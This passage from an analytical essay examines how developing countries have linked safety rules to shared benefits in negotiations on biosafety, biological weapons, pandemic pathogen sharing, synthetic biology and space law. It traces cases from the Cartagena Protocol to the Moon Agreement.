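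The funding outcome resembled that of the internet summit. Governments promised in Article 22 to cooperate on capacity-building, including help with biotechnology itself "to the extent that it is required for biosafety". A country could hope for training in assessing a modified crop, but the treaty did not entitle it to help in developing one. The protocol uses the convention's existing funding arrangements and sets no amount that any donor must pay. Falkner read the careful wording as a sign that donors wanted to avoid open-ended obligations. Some developing-country delegates in Montreal already doubted that the promises would bring them technology.

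The Like-Minded Group won on mandate and operative text, the first two of the four measures, but did poorly on money. It succeeded on the text in large part because it chose a right to refuse imports, which requires no aid from rich governments and which customs officers can apply at the border. The group also had the support of the EU, which had its own voters to satisfy and a market that exporters wanted.

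### The treaty in practice

The protocol took effect in September 2003 and now has more than 170 parties. The United States, Canada, Argentina and Australia, which together grew nearly all modified crops in 1998, have not joined. Brazil, which later became the second-largest grower, joined.

The absence of those exporters weakens the treaty less than it would an arms agreement, because a member country can still apply its own import law to American maize. The protocol also requires members' trade with non-members to be consistent with its objective. But the United States has no treaty duty to report its approvals to the Clearing-House or to make its exporters send notices, so importers depend partly on information provided voluntarily.

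Members set up a compliance committee in 2004. It can advise a government, recommend help or ask for a plan of action, and the members may issue a caution, but nobody can impose a fine or inspect a farm. Most of the committee's work has concerned late national reports and unfinished biosafety laws. That work helps show whether governments have built the required institutions, but it shows much less about whether shipments meet the rules. Checking shipments would require regular testing at ports, which many poorer members cannot afford.

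The parties have slowly filled some gaps. In 2006 they agreed that shipping documents should state that a shipment "contains" modified organisms if the exporter knows this from a system that keeps crops separate, and "may contain" them otherwise. They have also discussed newer techniques, including synthetic biology.

Rules on liability took longer to agree. Article 27 of the protocol had only promised a process for deciding who should pay for damage, with a target of four years. In October 2010 governments adopted the Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol, which obliges members to require whoever controls a modified organism to respond to significant damage to biodiversity, for instance by containing the organism or restoring a habitat. If the operator fails to act, the authorities may do so and recover the cost. Developing countries had wanted binding international rules on compensation,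 but the supplementary protocol leaves most of that to national law. It took effect in March 2018, and far fewer countries have joined it than the original protocol.

### Did the rules slow useful crops?

Before the Cartagena meeting, the American industry association BIO warned that a badly drafted protocol could impede technology transfer and research, and that costs and delays could offset much of biotechnology's benefit. The argument is most persuasive for crops that matter mainly to poor farmers. A company can recover the cost of a long risk assessment from maize sales in a large market, but a public laboratory working on cassava may have no such income. Where a government has too few qualified staff to answer an application, the rule that silence is not consent can keep a crop banned indefinitely.

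Defenders of the protocol reply that it gave importers a legal right to refuse, which mattered to countries that feared pressure from larger trading partners. Gupta's *Governing Biosafety in India* argues that the treaty makes national biosafety laws more legitimate and shifts responsibility for providing information onto producers, but does not change how much discretion governments have. If this is right, both the critics and the defenders overstate the treaty's effect on national decisions.

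Countries' decisions on modified crops support her argument. In 2002, before the protocol was in force, Zambia refused modified American maize sent as food aid during a food shortage, and several of its neighbors accepted such maize only after it was milled, so that nobody could plant it. India and Bangladesh both joined the protocol, which permitted them to treat the same crop differently. India's environment minister halted an insect-resistant eggplant in 2010, although the country's regulators had ruled in its favor, while Bangladesh approved one in 2013.

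It may still have contributed to the refusals by encouraging countries to write demanding laws before they had people to administer them. The lack of money made this worse. Without a laboratory, a government can refuse a crop just as easily, but it will find it much harder to approve one with confidence.

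## Making safety rules conditional on shared benefits: biological weapons, pathogens and synthetic biology

Developing countries wanted the safety rules in the biosafety talks, but in several other negotiations on biology, rich countries wanted the rules more, so developing countries could attach conditions to accepting them. They would open laboratories to inspectors or hand over virus samples only in return for technology, medicines or money. Making agreement on one matter conditional on agreement on another is called issue linkage.

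A made-up example shows how linking two issues can make an agreement possible. Suppose that with inspections a rich country gains 10 points and a poor one loses 3, while with a laboratory program the rich country loses 4 and the poor one gains 6. If they negotiate the two separately, the poor country refuses the inspections and the rich one refuses to pay for the laboratories. A combined deal leaves the rich country 6 points better off and the poor one 3.

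Linkage can also prevent an agreement. If the rich country values inspections at only 2 points, the package leaves it worse off and it rejects it. If the poor country doubts that the laboratories will open, it will value the promise at much less than 6 points. Linking the two issues also means that a dispute over either one blocks both.

### Inspections and Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention

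The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and now has almost 190 members. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but does not provide for inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

Under Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention, members promise "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful purposes, wording taken almost word for word from the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Article III forbids them to help anyone make biological weapons. The same fermenter can produce a vaccine or anthrax, so when a government blocks an export under Article III, the buyer can accuse it of breaking Article X. Since 1985 the Australia Group, made up mostly of rich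 supplier countries, has coordinated controls on such exports, which many developing countries have long resented.

Demands for verification grew in the early 1990s, after Russia admitted that the Soviet Union had run a huge secret weapons program and UN inspectors uncovered a smaller one in Iraq. In 1994 the members set up a group to negotiate a protocol and told it to work on compliance and Article X together, so the two were linked from the start.

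By the spring of 2001 the group's chair had produced a draft of about 200 pages. Under it, governments would declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, accept visits to some of them, and let investigators in if another member suspected a violation. A new organization would run the system, with a committee to promote cooperation.

The United States rejected the draft on 25 July 2001. American officials said that the inspections would not catch a determined cheat, that they would expose biodefense work and company secrets, and that the protocol could weaken export controls. That December, the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and the talks never resumed.

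Linking safety rules to shared benefits was probably not the main reason the protocol failed. Disputes over export controls had taken up much of the negotiation, and several developing countries were still unhappy with that part of the draft, but the United States objected mainly to the inspections. It saw little value in them, so reducing the concessions on technology would probably not have changed its mind. The European Union was willing to finish the negotiation on the basis of the same draft.

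### The working group created in 2022

In December 2022 the members tried a more modest trade, creating a working group to strengthen the convention and asking it to develop two mechanisms. One would help developing countries obtain training and equipment under Article X, and the other would review scientific advances that might affect the convention. Verification was also on the agenda, but most of the practical bargaining concerned the two mechanisms, which delegations treated as a package. A scientific review panel was easier to accept than inspectors because it did not threaten company secrets. Donors also faced a smaller financial commitment, since drafts of the cooperation mechanism relied on voluntary contributions.

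Delegates nearly reached consensus on both mechanisms in December 2024. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), by an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the group's ninth and next-to-last session in August 2026. Small consultation groups made progress on the scientific mechanism, including when it would report. Delegates remained divided over transfer controls along the same lines as in the 1990s, with some putting access to materials and technology first and others defending each state's right to refuse a risky export.

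The group then had five negotiating days left. It began its final session in Geneva on 7 December 2026, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that the convention still had no permanent body to assess science, no dedicated mechanism for cooperation and no means of verifying compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). So four years of talks had not yet produced either half of the package. Any recommendations will go to a review conference in 2027, where members must again agree by consensus.

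There is also pressure to cover more kinds of threat. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026), written for the UN's disarmament research institute, argues that new measures should cover threats to agriculture and equipment, as well as risks that AI increases. This is a reasonable description of the danger, but it could make the bargain harder to reach, because governments have reason to refuse more exports when they regard more materials and knowledge as dangerous.

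### Influenza samples for vaccines

For decades, national laboratories had sent influenza viruses free of charge to a network run by the World Health Organization (WHO). The network's experts used them to track the virus and choose strains for vaccines, which companies then made and sold. By early 2007 Indonesia had recorded more human deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country, and other countries urgently needed its virus samples. Indonesia then announced that it had stopped sending them.

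The health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain without Indonesia's permission. Indonesia would probably not be able to buy that vaccine in a pandemic, because the world's factories could make only a small fraction of the doses needed and rich governments had already reserved much of the output. Indonesia argued that it had sovereign rights over the virus, as countries have over their plants and animals under the Convention on Biological Diversity. Many lawyers and scientists doubted that governments had meant that rule to cover pathogens, but other developing countries supported Indonesia's demand for a fairer system.

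Indonesia's refusal put the matter on the agenda of the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, within months, but agreement took another four years. During that time, rich countries again bought most of the early vaccine in the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and donated doses reached poorer countries late. That experience may have done as much as the refusal to persuade governments that the old system was unfair.

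In May 2011 the Assembly adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Member states should share samples of influenza viruses with pandemic potential, and companies pay for the benefit in two ways:

- A vaccine maker that receives the samples signs a contract with WHO and picks at least two commitments from a list. It can, for example, donate at least 10 percent of its pandemic vaccine as it comes off the line, or reserve at least 10 percent for WHO at an affordable price.
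- Companies that use the network together pay half of what it cost to run, which came to $28 million a year. WHO spends most of this on laboratories and surveillance in countries that need them, and keeps the rest for emergencies.

The contracts bind the companies that sign them, although the framework itself is not a treaty. Through them, WHO has secured promises of hundreds of millions of vaccine doses. No influenza pandemic has yet tested these promises, and a government may be tempted to block exports while its own citizens are waiting for vaccine. The yearly payments are better proven, because companies have made them since 2012. They have been a much more reliable source of money than the voluntary rule behind the Digital Solidarity Fund.

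### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

The 2011 framework covers only influenza. After Covid-19, governments tried to make a similar exchange for other pathogens, and on 20 May 2025 the World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding. Under Article 12, countries would quickly share pathogens and their genetic sequences. During a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would aim to make 20 percent of its production of vaccines, medicines and tests available to WHO. It would donate at least 10 percent of its production and reserve the rest of the 20 percent at affordable prices.

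These percentages are already in the adopted text, but governments left the rules for running the system to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. Benefit-sharing is a duty to share part of the gains from a technology or resource with other states. Countries cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, and sixty must then ratify it.

The Assembly was supposed to adopt the annex in May 2026, but negotiators were not ready. After two more weeks of talks in November, they committed to finishing it in time for the May 2027 Assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

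Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that in September delegates still disagreed about what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential, what a government must do after detecting one, which laboratories and databases may take part, and to whom an advisory group should report. The mood was calm, and some delegations saw no reason to hurry because so much depended on the details. The account comes from Third World Network, which has campaigned for developing countries' demands, so it may make the delay seem less worrying than it was. Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) reported that one of the agreement's architects was warning that same month about the harm delay could do. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, reports that Anne-Claire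 Amprou, France's ambassador for global health, joined the leadership of the talks in November.

The whole exchange depends on the question of databases. In 2007 a vaccine maker needed a physical sample of a virus, which Indonesia could withhold. In January 2020 Chinese scientists posted the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus online, and the American company Moderna designed its vaccine within days without receiving a sample. Once a sequence is in an open database, anyone can copy it, so the country that found the virus has nothing left to withhold.

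Developing countries have therefore wanted databases that identify their users and bind them to share benefits. Many scientists and rich countries reply that registration could slow research when speed matters most. Both concerns are reasonable. A light registration rule might take researchers a few minutes to follow, but a rule that made every user negotiate a contract could delay them by weeks.

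Another difficulty is that the United States left WHO in January 2026. American companies could still sign contracts with WHO, but their government would have no duty under the agreement to let the doses leave the country.

### Gene drives and the 2018 decision

Synthetic biology involves designing new biological parts and organisms or redesigning existing ones. Governments discuss it mainly under the Convention on Biological Diversity, the parent treaty of the Cartagena Protocol. They have disagreed most sharply over gene drives. An engineered gene drive passes to nearly all of an animal's offspring, instead of the usual half or so, so it can spread through a wild population even if it harms the animals that carry it. Researchers hope to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that transmit malaria, which kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa. But a released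 drive could cross borders and might be impossible to recall.

Campaign groups asked for a moratorium on gene drives. African governments had strong reasons to be careful about one, because their citizens would gain most if the technology worked and would also live with the consequences of a mistake. Intellectual Property Watch (2018) reported that a draft at the November 2018 conference in Sharm El-Sheikh already called for a precautionary approach to gene drives, while delegates were still arguing about whether to single out gene editing.

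Members of the Convention on Biological Diversity then adopted decision 14/19 by consensus. It calls on governments to consider releasing gene drive organisms, even for experiments, only after a scientifically sound risk assessment of each case and with measures in place to limit harm. Where appropriate, governments should also seek the consent of indigenous peoples and local communities that might be affected. Supporters of research could accept the decision because it did not forbid releases, and critics could accept it because it set conditions for them. However, it was a recommendation, and nobody checks whether governments follow it.

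The decision also called for "broad and regular horizon scanning", which means looking for new techniques and assessing their possible effects before they come into wide use. This modest provision for early warning cost little compared with inspection.

### From scanning to capacity-building

Governments also combined the two aims in the biodiversity plan they adopted in 2022. One of its targets is that every country should have measures both for biosafety and for sharing the benefits of biotechnology. *International synthetic biology policy developments and implications for global biodiversity goals* (2025), a review by two employees of the chemical company BASF, discusses this "biosafety" target as part of the policy setting for synthetic biology.

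The balance changed in Cali, Colombia, in November 2024. Governments again endorsed precaution in decision 16/21, published as the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology* (2024). But according to Third World Network, they did not explicitly continue the horizon scanning, and they turned their attention to capacity-building, technology transfer and knowledge-sharing. A new expert group continued the assessment on a smaller scale, despite what Third World Network described as concerted efforts to end the process.

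The new group also had a broader task. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the Ad Hoc Technical Expert Group on Synthetic Biology* (2026), it had to identify the current and potential benefits of synthetic biology as well as the positive and negative effects of recent developments. Doing both in a four-day meeting leaves less time for early warning.

Cali is therefore a poor example of linkage. In a linked bargain, the safety provision and the benefit pass together, with each side accepting one to get the other, but in Cali the benefit partly displaced the safety provision.

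Both camps then tried to define what capacity-building would mean. In its *CBD SBSTTA 28 Position Paper on Synthetic Biology* (2026), the Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research urged governments to adopt an action plan on capacity-building and make it a priority, because many countries lack the means to explore what the technology could do for them. Third World Network wanted countries to assess new developments in areas including AI and computational biology, artificial cells and the engineering of microbial communities. It also argued that capacity-building should include the skills for these assessments. Third World Network's request fits the convention's past promises better, but the two need not conflict. A scientist who can build a modified microbe has learned much of what a regulator needs to know about it, though not how to judge its effects in a river or a field.

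Negotiators met in Nairobi from late July to mid-August 2026, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27 July* (2026) lists recommendations on synthetic biology among the results. Third World Network reported that negotiators found the practical side of the action plan less contentious than the rest. But the Convention on Biological Diversity draft they sent to the October conference still had square brackets, which mark text not yet agreed, around adopting the plan and creating another expert group.

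Governments meeting in Yerevan, Armenia, adopted nearly 50 decisions, including one on synthetic biology. The Convention on Biological Diversity's announcement, *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), does not specify which of the bracketed options they chose. Whatever they chose, money for capacity-building will be scarce. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that rich countries missed their target of providing at least $20 billion a year for nature by 2025, and that delegates complained of a 27 percent fall in environmental funding for 2026–30. Governments agreed on criteria for a permanent financial mechanism after 2030, but did not immediately create the new fund that many developing countries wanted.

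### When linkage worked

The influenza framework is the clearest success among these cases, and it had three advantages. Vaccine makers needed the samples quickly, because the virus keeps changing and a vaccine made from an old strain may work poorly. The benefits were measurable in doses and dollars. The payers were easy to identify, since only a limited number of companies make influenza vaccine and each has to sign a contract to get the viruses.

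| Negotiation | What states could withhold | Benefit in return | Payer | Result by December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Influenza framework | Virus samples | Doses and $28 million a year | Companies using the network | In operation since 2011 |
| Pandemic Agreement | Samples and, less easily, sequences | 20 percent of production | Manufacturers that sign contracts | Adopted, but not open for signature |
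| Biological Weapons Convention | Consent to stronger rules | "Fullest possible exchange" | Governments in general | Neither a protocol nor the two mechanisms |
| Synthetic biology | Consent to a decision | Training and technology | Donors who choose to give | Decisions, with little money behind them |

The Biological Weapons Convention has none of these three advantages. Rich countries may want stronger rules, but they can wait another year for them. Nobody can say when an exchange is the "fullest possible", so nobody can prove that a government has failed to provide it. And companies often own the equipment that governments promise to share.

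Another benefit-sharing scheme suggests that making a benefit countable does not ensure that it is delivered. In Cali, governments also agreed that large companies that use genetic sequences taken from nature, in industries such as drugs and cosmetics, should pay a small percentage of their profits or revenue into a fund. The rates were clear, but the payments were voluntary, and Carbon Brief reports that the fund was nearly empty two years later. Most of the sequences were already in open databases, so companies that declined to pay could still use them. It was also hard to show which company had used which sequences.

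One success does not establish a rule, and the 2009 pandemic may have helped the influenza talks in ways other negotiations cannot repeat. But the pattern also fits the Cartagena Protocol, where importing countries could close a market that exporters needed every season. It also explains why the Pandemic Agreement has gone further than the biological weapons talks but is still unfinished. The agreement's benefit can be counted, but negotiators have not settled how to track the sequences or the people who use them.

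### Does linkage hold safety hostage?

Critics of linkage say that no government should bargain with something that could save lives everywhere. While Indonesia withheld its samples, scientists knew less about how H5N1 was changing in the country where it had killed the most people. If the virus had begun to spread easily between humans, they might have noticed later, and Indonesians would have been among the first to die. Linkage also rewards whoever controls the most dangerous material, which is a poor way to decide who deserves help.

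Defenders of linkage reply that without shared benefits, poorer countries have no reason to accept the burdens of safety rules. Reporting an outbreak, for example, can lead to travel bans. In November 2021 South African scientists identified the Omicron variant and promptly told the world, and dozens of countries responded by banning flights from southern Africa. That may make the next government to find a new variant less willing to report it. Inspections and risk assessments also take up trained staff, who in a poor country could be working on diseases it already has. Under the old influenza system, developing countries supplied viruses for years with no assured claim on the vaccines.

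The reply explains convincingly why countries link issues, but the danger remains. The urgency of an outbreak makes a threat to withhold samples effective, but also makes it harmful to carry out. The best way to avoid this is to agree in advance on what countries will receive for sharing samples, so that nobody has to bargain during an outbreak. The 2011 framework did this for influenza, and the Pandemic Agreement is meant to do it for other pathogens.

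Until governments finish the annex, however, the whole agreement is on hold, including its provisions on surveillance and on preventing diseases from spreading from animals to people. Rich countries could fairly complain that those provisions would help everyone now. But developing countries have good reason to keep them tied to the annex. In the Cartagena Protocol and at the internet summit, they settled for promises of money and had little leverage left when it didn't come.

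## Rules among the spacefaring states and claims by everyone else: the space treaties

Indonesia could withhold virus samples that vaccine makers needed, but most developing countries had nothing comparable when governments began writing rules for space. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, a rule that at the time restricted only the two of them. Over the next thirty years developing countries asked for a share in the benefits of space, and the states with rockets could refuse most of these requests.

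### Seats and votes in the space committee

The General Assembly set up an ad hoc committee on the peaceful uses of outer space in December 1958, a little over a year after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Of its eighteen members, only the Soviet Union, Poland and Czechoslovakia were communist states. Soviet officials called the committee "one-sided and heavily weighted in favor of the Western powers", according to the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*, and all three communist states boycotted it. India and the United Arab Republic, a union of Egypt and Syria, also stayed away because they saw little use in a committee without the Soviet Union.

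The permanent committee that replaced it in December 1959 had 24 members, including four more Soviet allies, but it did almost no work for two years because the superpowers disagreed about how it should vote. The Soviet bloc was still a minority and would have lost most contested votes, so it wanted decisions by agreement. In March 1962, after the Assembly had added Chad, Mongolia, Morocco and Sierra Leone, the chair announced that members would try to work without voting. The Heritage Foundation's *How the U.N. Is Off Course in Outer Space*, a hostile account of the committee, confirms that both superpowers accepted this rule.

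Consensus formally gave each of the 28 members a veto, but a small state that used it would have stopped the main talks on space law and annoyed a superpower whose aid it might need. Small states also found it difficult to attend. In 1962 Chad's ambassador in Washington also represented the country at the UN, and Chad missed all the 1966 meetings at which the committee discussed the space treaty. The superpowers settled many of their disagreements in private and then brought the results to the other members. The committee has since grown to 104 states, according to *Members of the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space*, a list kept by the UN's space office (UNOOSA).

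### Why both superpowers wanted the ban

Canada and Mexico, which had no nuclear weapons of their own, pressed for a separate ban on putting such weapons in space. Canada proposed one in 1962, and Mexico submitted a draft treaty in June 1963. The idea succeeded because each superpower had its own reasons to accept it.

American officials thought a bomb in orbit would cost more and hit its target less accurately than a missile on the ground or in a submarine. They still worried that the Soviet Union would put bombs in orbit, since its engineers were developing a missile that could enter orbit and approach the United States from the south, behind the early-warning radars. A ban might prevent an expensive new competition. *The Province of All Mankind* (Buono, 2025) explains that a ban would also help protect American spy satellites. If governments condemned only bombs in orbit as aggressive,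 the United States could present its military satellites as peaceful.

American leaders also needed to repair their country's reputation. In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton hydrogen bomb about 250 miles above the Pacific. The test, called Starfish Prime, endangered satellites, added radiation that threatened future astronauts, and drew protests from scientists and governments around the world.

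In October 1962 Soviet officials still insisted that any ban come with the removal of American bases in Europe and Asia, but they dropped this demand within a year. The Cuban missile crisis had made arms control more urgent, and Soviet spy satellites had become useful enough for the Soviet Union to stop objecting to American ones. Buono adds that Soviet leaders were slowly realizing that their secrecy led Americans to overestimate Soviet strength. The General Assembly unanimously adopted the ban in October 1963 as a non-binding resolution.

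The two sides could agree partly because neither insisted on inspecting the other's satellites. The United States usually refused arms control without inspections, but President Kennedy asked whether a simple declaration might suit American interests in this case. A senior defense official later told the Senate that the Soviet Union could hide a small number of bombs in orbit, but that these would not be a significant threat.

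American planners also kept their options open. In the State Department's *Planning Implications for National Security of Outer Space in the 1970s*, a committee of officials recommended avoiding such weapons as long as the Soviet Union did, but reconsidering if the United States invented one that would radically shift the military balance in its favor and no binding agreement prohibited it. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on an October 1963 meeting, American negotiators had preferred the term "weapons of mass destruction" to "nuclear weapons" because the Defense Department apparently wanted to leave room for nuclear weapons against satellites. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, October 8, among Committee of Principals* records that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had wanted to keep the right to put small nuclear weapons in orbit, though their representative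 conceded that using it would mean withdrawing from the arrangement.

### A narrow ban and a broad promise

The superpowers turned the ban into law in the Outer Space Treaty, which they signed in January 1967. The drafts they had submitted the previous June were similar and took much of their wording from earlier UN resolutions and the Antarctic Treaty. The American ambassador recalled that the two delegations already agreed on about 80 percent when talks began in Geneva.

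Article IV bars states from stationing weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on the Moon or elsewhere in space, and from building military bases or testing weapons on the Moon or other celestial bodies. *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security*, published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, points out that the article does not cover conventional weapons in orbit, nuclear missiles that pass through space on their way to a target, or most anti-satellite weapons. India had called the omission of conventional weapons "disastrous". Later attempts to limit weapons in space have tried to fill these gaps.

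Two days before the treaty was signed, the Soviet Union successfully tested its orbital missile. When the American defense secretary announced the Soviet program that November, he suggested that it did not violate the treaty because the missile would not complete a full orbit. Some American officials considered it a clear violation, but the government chose not to press the matter because it thought the weapon inferior to ordinary missiles.

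The development promise is in Article I of the United Nations' *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, which requires states to explore and use space "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries", whatever their level of development. The Soviet draft had similar words in the preamble, and Brazil got them moved into the first article. The move would normally strengthen the promise, but the sentence does not specify the benefit or who must provide it. It could mean giving away technology, dividing up resources or merely publishing scientific data.

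The United Arab Republic tried to make the promise more definite by proposing that states exploring space give "facilities" to states that could not, but the proposal failed. The chair of the US Senate's foreign relations committee still feared that developing countries expected free use of American communications satellites. The committee recorded its understanding that Article I left the United States free to decide how it shared the benefits of its space program, and the Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 0.

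Developing countries did better where they had something to withhold. The Soviet Union wanted a rule that any state letting one country build a satellite-tracking station must offer the same access to all. Brazil and Mexico, which had agreements with the United States on such stations, objected together with Japan and Australia. The Soviet negotiators dropped the demand, and in return the United States accepted that visits to bases on the Moon would require advance notice and reciprocity.

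Liberia, a small state, made its own security argument. President William Tubman proposed that governments suspend space exploration for several years, arguing that people's knowledge was growing faster than their understanding. He compared rockets with earlier inventions that had promised freedom but brought slavery or war. He said of the great powers, "Their catastrophes are usually ours", meaning that a country with no rockets could still suffer from other countries' mistakes. Neither superpower had any reason to stop, and the treaty does not include a pause.

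### Five development claims

After 1967, developing countries tried to turn the general promise of benefit into particular rights.

| Year | Text | Main request | Form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1976 | Bogotá Declaration | Sovereignty over the orbit above the equator | Statement by a few states |
| 1979 | Moon Agreement | Shared control of lunar resources | Treaty with few parties |
| 1982 | Broadcasting principles | Agreement before foreign satellite television begins | Assembly resolution, by vote |
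| 1988 | Orbital allotment plan | A reserved position for every country | Binding rules of the telecommunications union |
| 1996 | Declaration on space benefits | Attention to poorer countries' needs | Assembly resolution, by consensus |

### The orbit above the equator

A satellite about 22,300 miles above the equator circles the Earth once a day, so it appears to stand still from the ground and a fixed dish can stay pointed at it. This makes the geostationary orbit ideal for telephone and television signals, but it is crowded. Ronalds, a former deputy director of the broadcaster Voice of America, cited an estimate that satellites serving the northern hemisphere should be four or five degrees apart to avoid interfering with each other. At that spacing, the orbit has room for only 72 to 90 positions, many of them over oceans. Better equipment and the use of different frequencies allow more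 satellites, but in the 1970s governments had reason to fear that the best positions would run out.

The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, mostly gave out positions in geostationary orbit on a first-come, first-served basis. Once a country registered its satellite, later arrivals had to avoid interfering with it. Poorer countries expected that by the time they could afford satellites, richer ones would hold the useful positions. The Georgetown Space Law Group's *The Geostationary Orbit* called the orbit one of the "most hotly disputed passageways" for information.

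Eight equatorial countries, including Colombia, Indonesia and Kenya, met in Bogotá in December 1976 and claimed the parts of the geostationary orbit above their own territory. They argued that the orbit is a natural resource of the countries beneath it because it exists due to the Earth's gravity, and that no treaty had defined where space begins. The spacefaring states replied that the Outer Space Treaty forbids national claims in space. The eight could not reach the orbit to enforce their claim. The claim also offered little to other developing countries, which would have had to ask Colombia or Kenya for permission instead of competing with the United States.

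The wider demand for guaranteed access had much more success. In 1977 an ITU conference had already assigned positions for television satellites to countries in Europe, Africa and Asia. In 1982 ITU members agreed that access to the orbit should take account of developing countries' needs and "the geographical situation of particular countries", a small concession to the equatorial states. At a conference held in two sessions, in 1985 and 1988, they adopted a plan that gave every member at least one position, with frequencies for communications within its own territory. A country keeps its allotment even if it has no satellite.

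The United States and other satellite operators had argued for flexibility. Ronalds noted that a few large, advanced satellites can use the available frequencies more efficiently than many small national ones. A reserved position may also stay empty for decades. The compromise met much of this objection by applying the plan only to certain frequency bands that satellites hardly used and leaving the busiest commercial bands largely first-come, first-served.

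An allotment also does not include a satellite, which costs far more than many governments can pay. The ordinary rules could sometimes help a poor country more. In the late 1980s Tonga, a Pacific kingdom of about 100,000 people, used them to apply for sixteen positions and eventually obtained six, which it offered to foreign companies for a fee. Other countries complained that it was trading in a shared resource.

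### A vote on satellite television

Many developing countries also worried about satellites that could broadcast straight into people's homes. McPhail (1987), in *Electronic Colonialism*, describes this as one of their two main concerns about international communication, along with the influence of the large Western news agencies. These countries wanted foreign broadcasters to get the receiving country's consent first. The United States thought this requirement would enable censorship.

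The space committee failed to reach consensus, so supporters took a set of principles on satellite broadcasting to the General Assembly, which adopted them in December 1982 by 107 votes to 13, with 13 abstentions. A state that planned a broadcasting service was supposed to notify the receiving states, consult them if they asked, and begin only after reaching an agreement with them. The United States, Japan, Britain and West Germany voted against, and France abstained. The Soviet Union, which wanted to keep out Western programs and had proposed a treaty on the subject ten years earlier, voted in favor.

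The majority got the wording it wanted, but the principles were only a recommendation, and the states most likely to broadcast had rejected them. Satellite television spread across Asia and the Middle East in the 1990s without a general system of prior agreements. Governments that wanted to control it regulated dishes and cable companies at home, which they could do without a UN text.

Four years later the Assembly returned to consensus on a similar subject, satellites that photograph other countries' territory. Developing countries had wanted a say over the release of such images, but they settled for access to images of their own territory at a reasonable price, with no right to stop anyone from taking or selling them.

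### The common heritage of mankind

The Soviet Union proposed a separate treaty on the Moon in 1971, two years after Americans first landed there. Developing countries wanted it to include an idea from the talks on the deep seabed, that the minerals there were the "common heritage of mankind". Christopher Pinto, a Sri Lankan ambassador, explained what this meant for seabed miners: "If you take them away, you take away my property." The United States understood the phrase more loosely and thought companies could begin mining before governments agreed how to share the proceeds.

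The Soviet Union objected to the phrase "common heritage" itself. An American official told the Multinational Monitor (1980) that Soviet resistance to common heritage was the only reason the treaty had taken another four years. *Why the Moon Agreement was Adopted Despite Major States' Opposition* (Fukushima and Akiyama, 2026) uses UN negotiating records to identify the clauses on common heritage and a future system for mining as focal points of the negotiations.

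Negotiators settled the dispute by postponing most of it. The United Nations' *Agreement Governing the Activities of States*, usually called the Moon Agreement, repeated the 1967 promise of benefit for all countries. It declared the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind, but defined this mainly as a duty to set up an international system for mining once mining was about to become feasible. That system should share benefits fairly, with special consideration for developing countries and for those that had contributed to exploration. The Assembly adopted the agreement without a vote in December 1979. Governments could easily let it pass because each would decide separately whether to join.

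In the United States, the L-5 Society, a group of space-colony enthusiasts, campaigned against joining the agreement. It hired a lawyer who told senators that no company would spend billions of dollars on lunar mining before it knew the rules. Aerospace companies made similar arguments. Alexander Haig, then president of United Technologies, warned that developing countries wanted a right to the technology as well as the minerals. Two leading senators argued that the agreement would favor the Soviet Union, whose state-run space program did not need private investors.

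By July 1980 the State Department's legal adviser had admitted that the United States would not sign the Moon Treaty that year, according to *Moon Treaty Hearings* (1980), the L5 Society's own report in L5 News. The Reagan administration, which took office in January 1981, opposed the treaty outright.

The campaign helps explain the American decision, but the Soviet Union and China did not join either, and the Soviet Union had no aerospace companies lobbying its legislature. By joining, a state that could reach the Moon would have accepted limits on what it could take there and received little in return. Most developing countries also stayed out. A poor country gains little from a promise to share lunar minerals when none of the states able to mine them has made it. The agreement has fewer than twenty parties, whereas the Outer Space Treaty has more than 110.

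### Why the allotment plan worked

Radio interference largely explains why the results for the orbit and the Moon differed. Suppose a newcomer puts a satellite one degree away from a company's telephone satellite and uses the same frequency. A dish too small to separate them receives both signals at once, so both operators lose service. Launching more satellites does not solve the problem, so each operator needs the others to respect its position.

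Developing countries could cause this kind of trouble without building rockets. Indonesia bought an American satellite and paid for its launch in 1976. By the end of 1985, Brazil, Mexico, India and the Arab League also had communications satellites. Every ITU member had one vote. A satellite operator that ignored the ITU's rules would have had a weaker claim to protection from interference, and operators also needed permission from the countries where they wanted to put ground stations and find customers. The United States therefore had good reason to stay in the system even when the majority asked for something it disliked.

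Interference alone was probably not enough to make the countries that already had satellites accept the plan. They also gave up little, because the plan left their existing positions and the most valuable frequencies mostly alone. If developing countries had demanded half the positions in the busiest bands, operators might have refused and relied on private arrangements among themselves.

Neither superpower needed a poor country's consent to land on the Moon, and a poor country could not obstruct an American or Soviet mine there. The value of lunar minerals was also uncertain, so developing countries could not offer early access to them as part of a bargain.

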